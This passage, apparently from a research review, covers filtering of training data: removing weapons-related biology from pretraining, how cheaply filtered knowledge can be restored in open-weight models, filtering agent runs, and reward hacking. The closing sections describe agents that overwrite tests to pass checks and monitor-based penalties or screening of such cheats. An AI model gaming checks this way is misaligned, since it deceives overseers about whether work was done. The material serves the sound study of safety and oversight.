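2. A classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, decides which of the rest to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. However, EleutherAI didn't use both filtering stages throughout. Its "strong" filter was the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final training phase with more specialised text. Its "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore approved about 47% of the documents the blocklist had flagged in that phase. If it was right, the strong filter removed those documents wrongly.

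EleutherAI tested the 6.9-billion-parameter models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that relate to biological weapons but are harmless in themselves. The public version is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the unfiltered model's score of about 50%. EleutherAI therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, without having the model compare the options.

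On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous text. EleutherAI found no loss of ability outside biology on tests that included everyday reasoning and 53 academic and professional subjects.

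This is a good result, but the test probably overstates how well the filter works. The blocklist terms came from documents that the makers of WMDP had collected on the same subject, so the filter may be less effective against dangerous knowledge that the test doesn't cover. The test also measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

EleutherAI also tried teaching the models false information instead of just leaving out the true information, by adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess from hints in the questions.

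### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic's experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced the model's score on WMDP questions by 33%. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points, or about 9% of the original score. The larger figure comes from measuring both scores from 25%, which is what a model would get by guessing among four options:

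(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost about 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Measuring the loss relative to guessing is right because a model that knows nothing would still score 25%. But the unfiltered model's advantage is small, so dividing by it makes the result uncertain. Chen and colleagues give each score as accurate to ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the data are compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 22% to 44%.

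The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge to begin with. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, a score of 33.7% means it had learned about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% means about 8%. The filter removed some of this small amount of knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with a model that had much more.

Chen and colleagues found that a good score on a classifier test doesn't guarantee a good filter, which may be their most useful finding for other developers. They tested six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by language models. The best was a large model with written instructions about what counts as harmful, which had an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so in one version of the filter it checked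 the small model's decisions. Training on data filtered this way slightly increased a model's dangerous knowledge, while using the small classifier alone reduced it. The researchers think this happened because real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used in the test.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss dangerous text. For example, a long page on farming may contain one paragraph about a disease. Removing the page also removes the harmless farming text, but if the page stays, the model may learn from the paragraph. Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. GPT-2 picked up basic French from training on English documents, some of which quoted a little French.

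Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model reads the unwanted tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a marker replaces those tokens, so the model doesn't read them either. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology, the field closest to it.

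Removing medical tokens requires first identifying them, and billions of tokens are too many to label by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal numbers into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it would cover "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier on these labels. It uses the text before and after each token, since a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

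The researchers compared the two approaches at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of medical knowledge, the token filter reduced biology knowledge less than the document filter did. The largest token-filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered model, and no worse in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

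Token removal slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. These slowdowns are harder to interpret than the exam results because prediction error falls very slowly as computing increases, so a huge slowdown can mean a much smaller rise in error. If ten times as much computing reduces the error by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown raises it by about 50% and a 30-fold slowdown raises it by about 17%.

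Earlier evidence on toxic text suggests that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The models with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused ordinary questions. These models probably learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, which is harder to do with toxic text because insults consist mostly of familiar words.

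However, refusing questions because they are unfamiliar is imprecise. The filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to answer questions about one and refuse the other. The document-filtered model, when trained to refuse medical questions, refused ordinary ones almost as often.

### Larger models and labelling mistakes

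No classifier finds every dangerous document. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that the missed documents could matter more as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. A few might be enough to teach a dangerous ability. Yet Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

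These claims are compatible, because "more effective" compares a filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. Both get better at the removed subject as they grow, but the unfiltered one improves faster. Roland and colleagues found the same widening gap in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but their larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones. A regulator assessing whether a model is dangerous needs to know its absolute ability, which is hard to infer from a widening gap.

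Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was very sensitive to mistakes in the classifier's labels. A poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold to catch more medical text and used enough compute in pretraining. Unlike a document classifier, a token classifier could also improve on weak labels by learning the general pattern behind them.

### When the knowledge comes back

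A filter can only control what the model learns in training. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested its models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model that can search the web could find such passages itself, so its knowledge gap is much smaller than its exam results suggest.

EleutherAI replies that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is true of single facts. Its test required only those, because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. The reply is less reassuring about a capable model that could combine many papers and explain them to a beginner, which the test didn't cover either.

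Models with circuit breaking did resist using the abstracts, and combining circuit breaking with filtering protected better than either alone. However, none of the defences withstood every attack EleutherAI tried.

The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train one filtered model and give only vetted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory, access to a library of the documents removed from the training data. Those users would get the knowledge they need, and the company wouldn't have to train a second model.

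Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because people can train them further. EleutherAI's filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text, whereas circuit breaking quickly lost its effect. Rathi and Radford likewise found filtering harder to reverse than a leading method of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. But the alternatives in these comparisons are very weak.

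Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with suitable data and skills could spend less than $100 on computing to restore what EleutherAI's filter had removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputing that such results show filtering to be a real barrier.

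Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein and can then help predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Developers of biological models already filter training data. The data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells.

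The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. The widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, took out about 4.8% of the data. At every size, filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. On predicting mutations, the filter had a clear effect only at the two largest sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

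The average combines very different losses across virus families. Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and for some other families it was close to zero. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, so their scores had the most room to fall there.

The filter was also cheap to reverse, since restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most about 80 dollars in computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that. The estimate excludes the cost of finding the data, though most of the protein data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

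Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reached a similar conclusion by testing existing biological models. In some cases, the knowledge excluded from their training data could be recovered quickly. Filtering alone is therefore weak protection for these models, but few of them have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in 95% of leading language models and in only 1.4% of the other biological models it examined.

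One encouraging result from Maiwald and colleagues was that models mostly failed to learn about a missing virus family from the families that remained. Restricting access to a small amount of sensitive data might therefore work better than filtering data that anyone can download and put back.

### What defenders lose

A filter for dangerous biology can also remove knowledge that people use to prevent or treat disease. The studies measured this loss by testing models on subjects close to the one removed.

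| Study | Subject removed | Nearest subject tested for losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Weapons-related biology | School and college biology | At most a minor loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemistry and biology exam questions | No significant loss at the chosen threshold |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | Slight loss |
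| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Other proteins | Little change |

These results should reassure biology students more than vaccine researchers. EleutherAI left virology and medical genetics out of its test of harmless biology because they overlap too much with the dangerous topics, so it did not measure the losses most likely to affect people who defend against disease. Maiwald and colleagues count worse performance on any viral protein as a success for the filter, even though people who design vaccines and antiviral drugs also work with viral proteins. None of the four studies tested a task such as designing a vaccine, tracing an outbreak or advising a laboratory on how to handle a pathogen safely.

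Chen and colleagues found that a filter that was too strict did the most damage to chemistry and biology. A developer who lowers the threshold for removal to make up for a poor classifier, as Rathi and Radford suggest, will probably remove more text from these fields. With its weak filter, EleutherAI partly avoided this by replacing the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the overall share of scientific text about the same.

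People who ask a filtered model for help may not realise that anything is missing. When Rathi and Radford put common health questions to their token-filtered models, another model judged the answers correct only a tenth or a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both figures). Some answers were fluent but wrong. One listed cancer and heart disease among the causes of dry lips, and another described bone cysts as bacteria. Rathi and Radford had set out to remove medical knowledge, but these errors show what a laboratory worker might get from a model with an unintended gap in biosafety. Refusal training would at least replace some of the model's wrong answers with a statement that it can't help.

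Outsiders can rarely find out how much a commercial model has lost through filtering. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful content from their training data, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because each filter produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A company that wants one version for virologists and another for everyone else has to train two models. Roland and colleagues at the firm AE Studio worked with Anthropic to develop GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method for getting both versions from a single training run.

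For each dual-use subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model. The model trains on ordinary text in the normal way. When it trains on virology text, the virology module is always updated, but the general part of the model is updated only some of the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore ends up in the module. The developer can later delete the module for public use, or leave it in place for a vetted laboratory. Because each module can be kept or deleted separately, four modules allow 16 combinations.

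The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. Deletion had little effect on general ability. The five versions they compared took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

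GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, filtering had to treat all the unlabelled documents as harmless, so the model learned from the dangerous ones. GRAM kept every module switched on for those documents, and the virology module, for example, still learned much of the virology. Deleting the modules then removed more of the dual-use knowledge than filtering had. This could be an advantage in practice, but the researchers removed the labels at random, and real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document.

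However, GRAM creates a new security problem. It produces a model with the dangerous knowledge, which filtering can avoid, so the developer has to protect the modules from theft.

Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The largest test model had 5 billion parameters, and the tests measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could carry out useful or harmful tasks. Some dual-use abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them cleanly.

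## Training an agent only on successful or expert runs

Developers of agents filter runs as well as documents, most commonly by keeping only the successful ones. A stronger model or a person attempts a set of tasks, and an automatic check identifies which attempts worked. The developer discards the rest and fine-tunes the agent to imitate the actions in the remaining runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this method, known as rejection sampling fine-tuning, as standard for agents built on language models. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it for the first stage of training a data-analysis agent and kept about 36,000 examples of a strong model's work.

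This method is popular because it is simple. Someone has to check the result of each run, but nobody has to read the run itself. (Runs that pass the check by cheating are a separate problem.) The method also keeps the agent from learning the mistakes in failed runs. *AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which training on failures lowered performance. But the filter also removes most of the hard tasks and many examples of recovering from a mistake. And if the teacher knew something that the agent can't see, even flawless runs can mislead the agent.

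### Hard tasks go missing

Suppose a teacher attempts 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, once each, and succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones. The developer keeps only the successful runs, 400 easy and 50 hard, so easy tasks make up 89% of the training data.

Making more attempts at each task doesn't change the easy share if the developer keeps every success, because the selection formula depends only on the ratio of the keep rates, which is still 8 to 1. If the developer keeps at most one success per task, ten attempts at each task reduce the easy share to about 61%, because the teacher solves almost all the easy tasks at least once and about 65% of the hard ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A task that the teacher never solves stays out of the data no matter how many attempts it makes.

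Song and colleagues call this difficulty bias. They report that AgentInstruct, an earlier collection of 1,866 runs, excludes more than 90% of the runs generated for it because GPT-4, the teacher, failed in them.

To test for the bias, Song and colleagues used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which an agent looks for a product that fits a description. They trained a model on 300 of AgentInstruct's WebShop tasks and held back 50 others. The model scored worse on WebShop's official test than on the held-back tasks, both before and after training, so AgentInstruct's filtered tasks were easier. When they repeated this with tasks from AgentBank, their own collection, the trained model scored 62.3 on the held-back tasks and 62.8 on the official test.

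However, the bias barely affected the finished agent's performance. On the official test, the agent trained on AgentInstruct scored 62.4, only 0.4 points below the one trained on AgentBank. WebShop was also a mild test of the problem. Song and colleagues collected some of their own WebShop runs in the ordinary way because, they say, GPT-4 has a high success rate on it. The bias should matter more on tasks where the teacher usually fails.

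*Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) gives some evidence that training an agent only on successful runs favours simple subtasks, and that in very difficult environments the hard subtasks never enter the training data. The paper's method searches the expert's failed runs for useful actions, tests them by continuing the task from the states the expert had reached, and trains the agent on the ones that help. The resulting agent solved subtasks that agents trained only on successful runs never solved.

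AgentBank instead repairs failed runs through "answer forcing". The researchers show GPT-4 its failed run and the correct final answer, ask for a new run, and execute that run to check that it works. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on AgentBank averaged 29.5 on types of tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 21.9 for one trained on AgentInstruct. But AgentBank has 27 times as many runs as AgentInstruct, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including harder tasks.

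### Learning to recover from mistakes

A run without mistakes can't show an agent how to notice a mistake, undo it or decide to stop. Some successful runs contain a mistake that the teacher fixed, but a strong teacher makes fewer mistakes than its student, and probably different ones.

Small errors build on each other. An agent with a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step has a 64% chance of making at least one in 50 steps (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The mistake may leave a broken file or an error message unlike anything in the training data. The agent's next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which leads to still less familiar situations. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) explains that this problem, called covariate shift, is especially severe in tasks with many turns.

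Developers can easily miss an agent's poor recovery from mistakes if they test its predictions on held-back runs by the teacher, because those runs include only situations that the teacher reached. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work by typing commands to a computer, lists recovery among seven abilities such agents need. It notes that most evaluations focus on the final outcome and give only uneven evidence of recovery.

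Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, made training data from an agent's own failures:

1. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts tasks in a virtual machine. The researchers save the state of the machine at the end of each failed attempt.
2. They restore that state and have a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continue from there. It receives the history of the attempt and is told that it failed, but not which tests it failed.
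3. They keep the continuation if it passes the tests, is correctly formatted, obeys the task's explicit constraints and doesn't keep repeating a failed command.
4. The agent trains on the continuations that remain. It reads the failed attempt but learns to imitate only the repair.

This produced about 10,000 recoveries, and the researchers used 6,000 of them for fine-tuning. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour in its better attempts. In each round the agent made 16 attempts at each of eight tasks, plus 16 attempts to rescue each of two failed runs. These failed runs came from recent versions of the agent, so they changed as it improved, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations would gradually have gone out of date.

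On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the base model completed 20.2%. Fine-tuning on recoveries raised this to 25.8%. The agent reached 28.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.8% with the version that included rescue attempts.

The first of these gains is hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues didn't compare it with fine-tuning on ordinary successful runs by the same teacher. The agent may have benefited from the teacher's general skill rather than from the recoveries in particular. The comparison between the two kinds of reinforcement learning is better evidence, but the difference is only about six of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent also gained 20 points on a mathematics contest that doesn't involve a terminal, which suggests that the training improved other skills besides recovery.

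The researchers also measured recovery directly by checking what the agent did after each of five types of error. After every type, it recovered more often than both the base model and the ordinarily trained agent. But apart from errors in using commands, it recovered no more than 32% of the time.

### Finding a goal that a failed run achieved

A failed run can also be a good example of a different task. Suppose a user asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent correctly compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the limit. The run failed, but it would have succeeded if the user had only asked for a comparison.

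*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) finds such goals automatically. It first discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. From the rest, it extracts what the agent achieved, and a language model writes a request that the unaltered run would satisfy. A second model, trained by a different developer, must confirm that the run fulfils the new request.

Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, using 500 successful and 3,000 failed runs by GPT-3.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 tasks not used to collect the runs. The last three rows show results for Ding's method or a weakened version of it.

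| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No agent training | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with random requests | 20.4% |
| Relabelled runs, without first removing bad failures | 23.8% |
| Relabelled runs, full method | 26.5% |

Relabelling beat success-only training for all four models that Ding tested. The gains were 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. Human reviewers judged 97.1% of a sample of the relabelled WebArena runs valid.

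Correct labels can't explain the whole gain, however, because even the version with random requests scored 2.6 points higher than success-only training. The rest may have come from the larger amount of data or from the preference training (DPO) that Ding's method includes. Without DPO, the full method still scored 24.0%, compared with 17.8% for training on successes alone.

The gains may also be smaller for better agents. When Ding used the trained model to collect new failures and repeated the process twice, the model's score rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, and the system could relabel a smaller share of the failures each time. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and today's agents probably fail in ways that are harder to reuse.

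Relabelling is also risky when a run failed because it broke a rule. About 31% of the WebArena failures violated a constraint in the request. Dropping a price limit from the new request does no harm, but dropping an instruction not to delete anything turns the run into an example of deleting files for a user who hadn't mentioned them. The agent might then learn that deletion is fine unless someone forbids it. Ding doesn't report a test for this.

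Neither method teaches an agent when to give up. Xie and colleagues keep only recoveries that eventually succeed, and Ding turns failures into successes, so neither kind of data includes runs that end with the agent correctly reporting that it can't do the task. Developers would have to add such runs separately, for example by including impossible tasks.

### Which failures to discard

Filtering out failures does sometimes seem to help. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher's runs with training only on the successful ones. On one set of tasks, removing the failures cut more than a quarter of the data and changed the agent's score from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, it cut about half the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Both differences are within the margins of two to three points reported for each score, so the filter may not have made the agent better.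 But neither score fell, and training took less compute.

*ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trained agents to do machine learning research, also concluded that a smaller, strictly filtered dataset was much better. It compared keeping every run, keeping runs that reached a minimum score, and keeping only runs that beat a baseline solution. Lowering the threshold gave more data but also more poor runs.

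These results don't contradict Xie's and Ding's, since both also filtered heavily. In Ding's experiment, performance was 2.7 points lower when the bad runs weren't removed first. The model learned little from runs in which a tool had crashed, and agents that got stuck repeating one action produced few usable runs. These results suggest that an unrepaired failure on a hard task is a poor replacement for a missing success.

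The outcome of a run may also be the wrong thing to filter on. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained an agent to fine-tune other language models. Selecting runs by how the agent had behaved gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by outcome. The agent trained on runs selected by behaviour also had at least one successful training run in all 12 test settings, compared with 10 for the other agent. But selecting by outcome improved results in eight settings, while selecting by behaviour improved them in seven.

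*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) has a language model read each run in full before deciding whether to keep it. The model is told that a run's final success or failure is not enough to determine its value for training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* has a model judge each step separately, so that the agent can learn from the good steps in a run without imitating the bad ones. This improved on the usual method on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

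There is much less reason to discard failed runs when each step is judged separately. Training on raw failures does harm mainly because the agent learns to produce the actions that caused them. If the agent only reads those actions, as in *ReTerm*, it can learn what a mistake looks like without learning to make it. One version of Rathi and Radford's token filter did the same with medical text, which the model read but was not trained to produce.

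### What the expert knew

Imitation can fail even when every run is excellent and the developer keeps them all. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) points out that standard methods assume the learner sees what the expert saw. In its example, a driver obeys a speed limit that the learner can't see. If the driver went 30 in half of the recordings and 60 in the other half, and the roads otherwise look alike, the learner can only learn to go 30 half the time and 60 the other half, whatever the limit is. A prediction model has the same problem when a variable is missing from its data.

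De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that a learner can also go wrong by having too much information. For example, a car might have a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light is on in nearly every frame where the driver is braking, so a model trained on them may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the developer hides the dashboard during training, the model has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead. De Haan and colleagues call the mistake causal misidentification, or causal confusion.

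The car is an illustration, but the paper also reports experiments on simple control tasks, including a simulated one-legged robot and the video game Pong. The experiments compared two models, only one of which received the expert's previous action as an extra input (in the games, as a small number in the corner of the picture). This input was a good predictor because experts often repeat their last action. Both models could predict the expert's actions in held-back recordings almost perfectly. When they had to perform the tasks themselves, the model without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of recordings grew. The model with the extra input needed many more recordings to do so, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other model but played worse.

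De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving game. A model that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Removing the path information made the system safer, but a developer relying on the usual test, prediction accuracy, would have kept it.

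To fix this, the researchers first train one network to work with any subset of the inputs. They then find out which subset to trust, either by letting the network act and scoring the results or by asking the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. For example, an expert who sees the brake light on and an empty road will say not to brake, which shows that the network should not rely on the light.

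*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem in models that both predict and act. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include how the expert knew.

In those records, whoever opens a box finds a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no idea where the prize is and picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that box 1 was chosen, is

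*P*(1 | chose 1) = (1 × ½) ÷ (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would choose box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2, respectively. The model is now certain that it will find a prize, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still ½, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. They say that a model should update its beliefs on what it observes, but should treat its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about what was true beforehand.

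Something similar could happen to an agent that repairs computer systems. Suppose engineers usually learn from a phone call which service has failed, and restart it. An agent trained on their commands but not their calls may restart a service at random, then carry on as though it had found the fault.

Keeping only successful runs can produce the same false belief even when the teacher doesn't know where the prize is. If the teacher guesses and the developer discards every run that found a frog, the remaining records again show a prize behind every choice. Song and colleagues train their agents only on the agent's own words and actions, not on what the environment returns, so the agents don't learn to predict the prize directly. But the agents could still learn to write their next step as though the guess had been right.

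The problem disappears if the learner can see whatever guided the expert's choice, or can work it out from other observations. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both the brake light and Ortega's delusions as cases of a hidden common cause. In the car, danger on the road causes the braking, which turns on the light. Neither de Haan's experiments nor Ortega's calculation involved today's language-model agents, which may have enough general knowledge to avoid the simplest of these mistakes.

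### Choosing what to keep

If an agent fails mostly because it can't recover from mistakes, the most direct remedy is to keep failures in the training data together with their repairs. *ReTerm* tested this on a 2026 model, though a small one. Relabelling is cheaper, at about $3 for 3,000 runs, and needs no new attempts at the tasks. It best suits a developer who already has many failed runs, but the evidence for it comes from older models.

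A third choice is to let the learner act and have the expert correct it. In the best-known method, DAgger (2011), the learner attempts a task, the expert says what it would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner trains on those answers. The data then cover the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applied this to software agents by mixing the learner's turns with the expert's. An agent with 4 billion parameters completed 27.3% of the test tasks, more than published agents twice its size, and one with 8 billion completed 29.8%. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* uses a simpler version in which the expert takes over partway through the learner's run. Both methods need an expert during training, which is affordable if the expert is a model but expensive if it is a person.

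Correction doesn't help much if the expert's advice depends on something only the expert can see. The developer then has to record what the expert saw, including the documents, screens and messages behind each decision, and give the relevant parts to the learner. The relevant parts are the causes of the expert's decisions, not signs that the expert has already made them, such as the brake light.

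It may be easier to limit what the teacher sees when the teacher is a model. Xie and colleagues withheld the test results from theirs. Song and colleagues instead gave GPT-4 the correct answers. They also used a search program with access to the full state of the simulation for 1,927 runs in simulated rooms, so some runs may show an agent heading straight for an object it couldn't have known about. Human raters judged most of the runs produced with the answers to be about as good as ordinary ones, but they didn't check whether a learner without the answer could have made the same choices. Neither team compared a fully informed teacher with one limited to the learner's view. A developer could make this comparison by training two agents on the same tasks, one from each kind of teacher, and letting both attempt new tasks on their own.

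## Discarding an agent's bad behaviour during training

A developer who keeps every run that passes an automatic check also keeps the runs that passed by cheating. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a successful cheat gets the same reward as an honest solution. A trainer who can detect cheating can discard those runs (screening) or keep them and lower their scores (a penalty). Discarding cheats can make the agent more likely to cheat, whereas discarding failed runs for poor quality mostly leaves it with fewer examples of hard tasks.

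### How a run's score changes the agent

A common training method, GRPO, works like this:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times.
2. An automatic check gives each run a score.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each run's score. The result is the run's advantage.
4. Training makes every action in a run with a positive advantage more likely, and every action in a run with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage causes a larger change.

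The method doesn't identify which action led to the score, so all the actions in a run share the credit or blame. A harmful action in a successful run therefore becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

Suppose an agent must write a program that passes some tests, and it can overwrite the tests. It makes four attempts. The first is an honest failure, which scores 0, and the second is an honest success, which scores 1. In the third, the agent solves the problem but also overwrites the tests, and scores 1. The fourth is a pure cheat, in which the program is wrong but passes because the agent overwrote the tests. The table shows the advantage of each run under four treatments of the cheat.

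| Run | Cheat keeps its score of 1 | Cheat discarded | Cheat scored 0 | Cheat scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | −0.75 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Honest success | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Correct, but overwrote the tests | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Pure cheat | +0.25 | none | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| Both overwriting runs together | +0.50 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.50 |

With the cheat discarded, the average of the other three scores is 0.67. The run that solved the problem and overwrote the tests gains 0.33, exactly as much as the honest success, so overwriting still becomes more likely. With the cheat kept at −1, the average is 0.25 and the two overwriting runs add up to −0.5, so overwriting becomes less likely. The cheat was the only run in the group that counted against overwriting, and screening removed it. (Adding up advantages is a simplification, but it gives the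 direction of the change.)

Screening can even make overwriting look useful. Suppose the agent makes 16 attempts and overwrites the tests in eight of them. Two of the eight honest runs solve the problem and six fail. Two of the eight overwriting runs also solve it, and the other six are cheats. Screening removes the cheats, leaving two overwriting runs, both successful, alongside all eight honest runs. The average score is now 0.4. Measured against that average, the overwriting runs gain 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 in total and the honest runs lose 1.2. Overwriting gets this credit without helping the agent solve the problem, because the filter kept all its successes and none of its failures.

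### Screening with perfect labels

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared screening and penalties by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The model could initially solve about 20% of the problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5.

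At each of 400 training steps, the model attempted 16 problems 16 times each. The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the problems. With no intervention, cheats came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs.

The researchers tested three ways to detect cheating: the true labels, a probe of the model's internal numbers, and a judge (a larger language model that reads the answer). They also tested three responses to it: a fixed penalty, a penalty that grew with the monitor's score for cheating, and screening.

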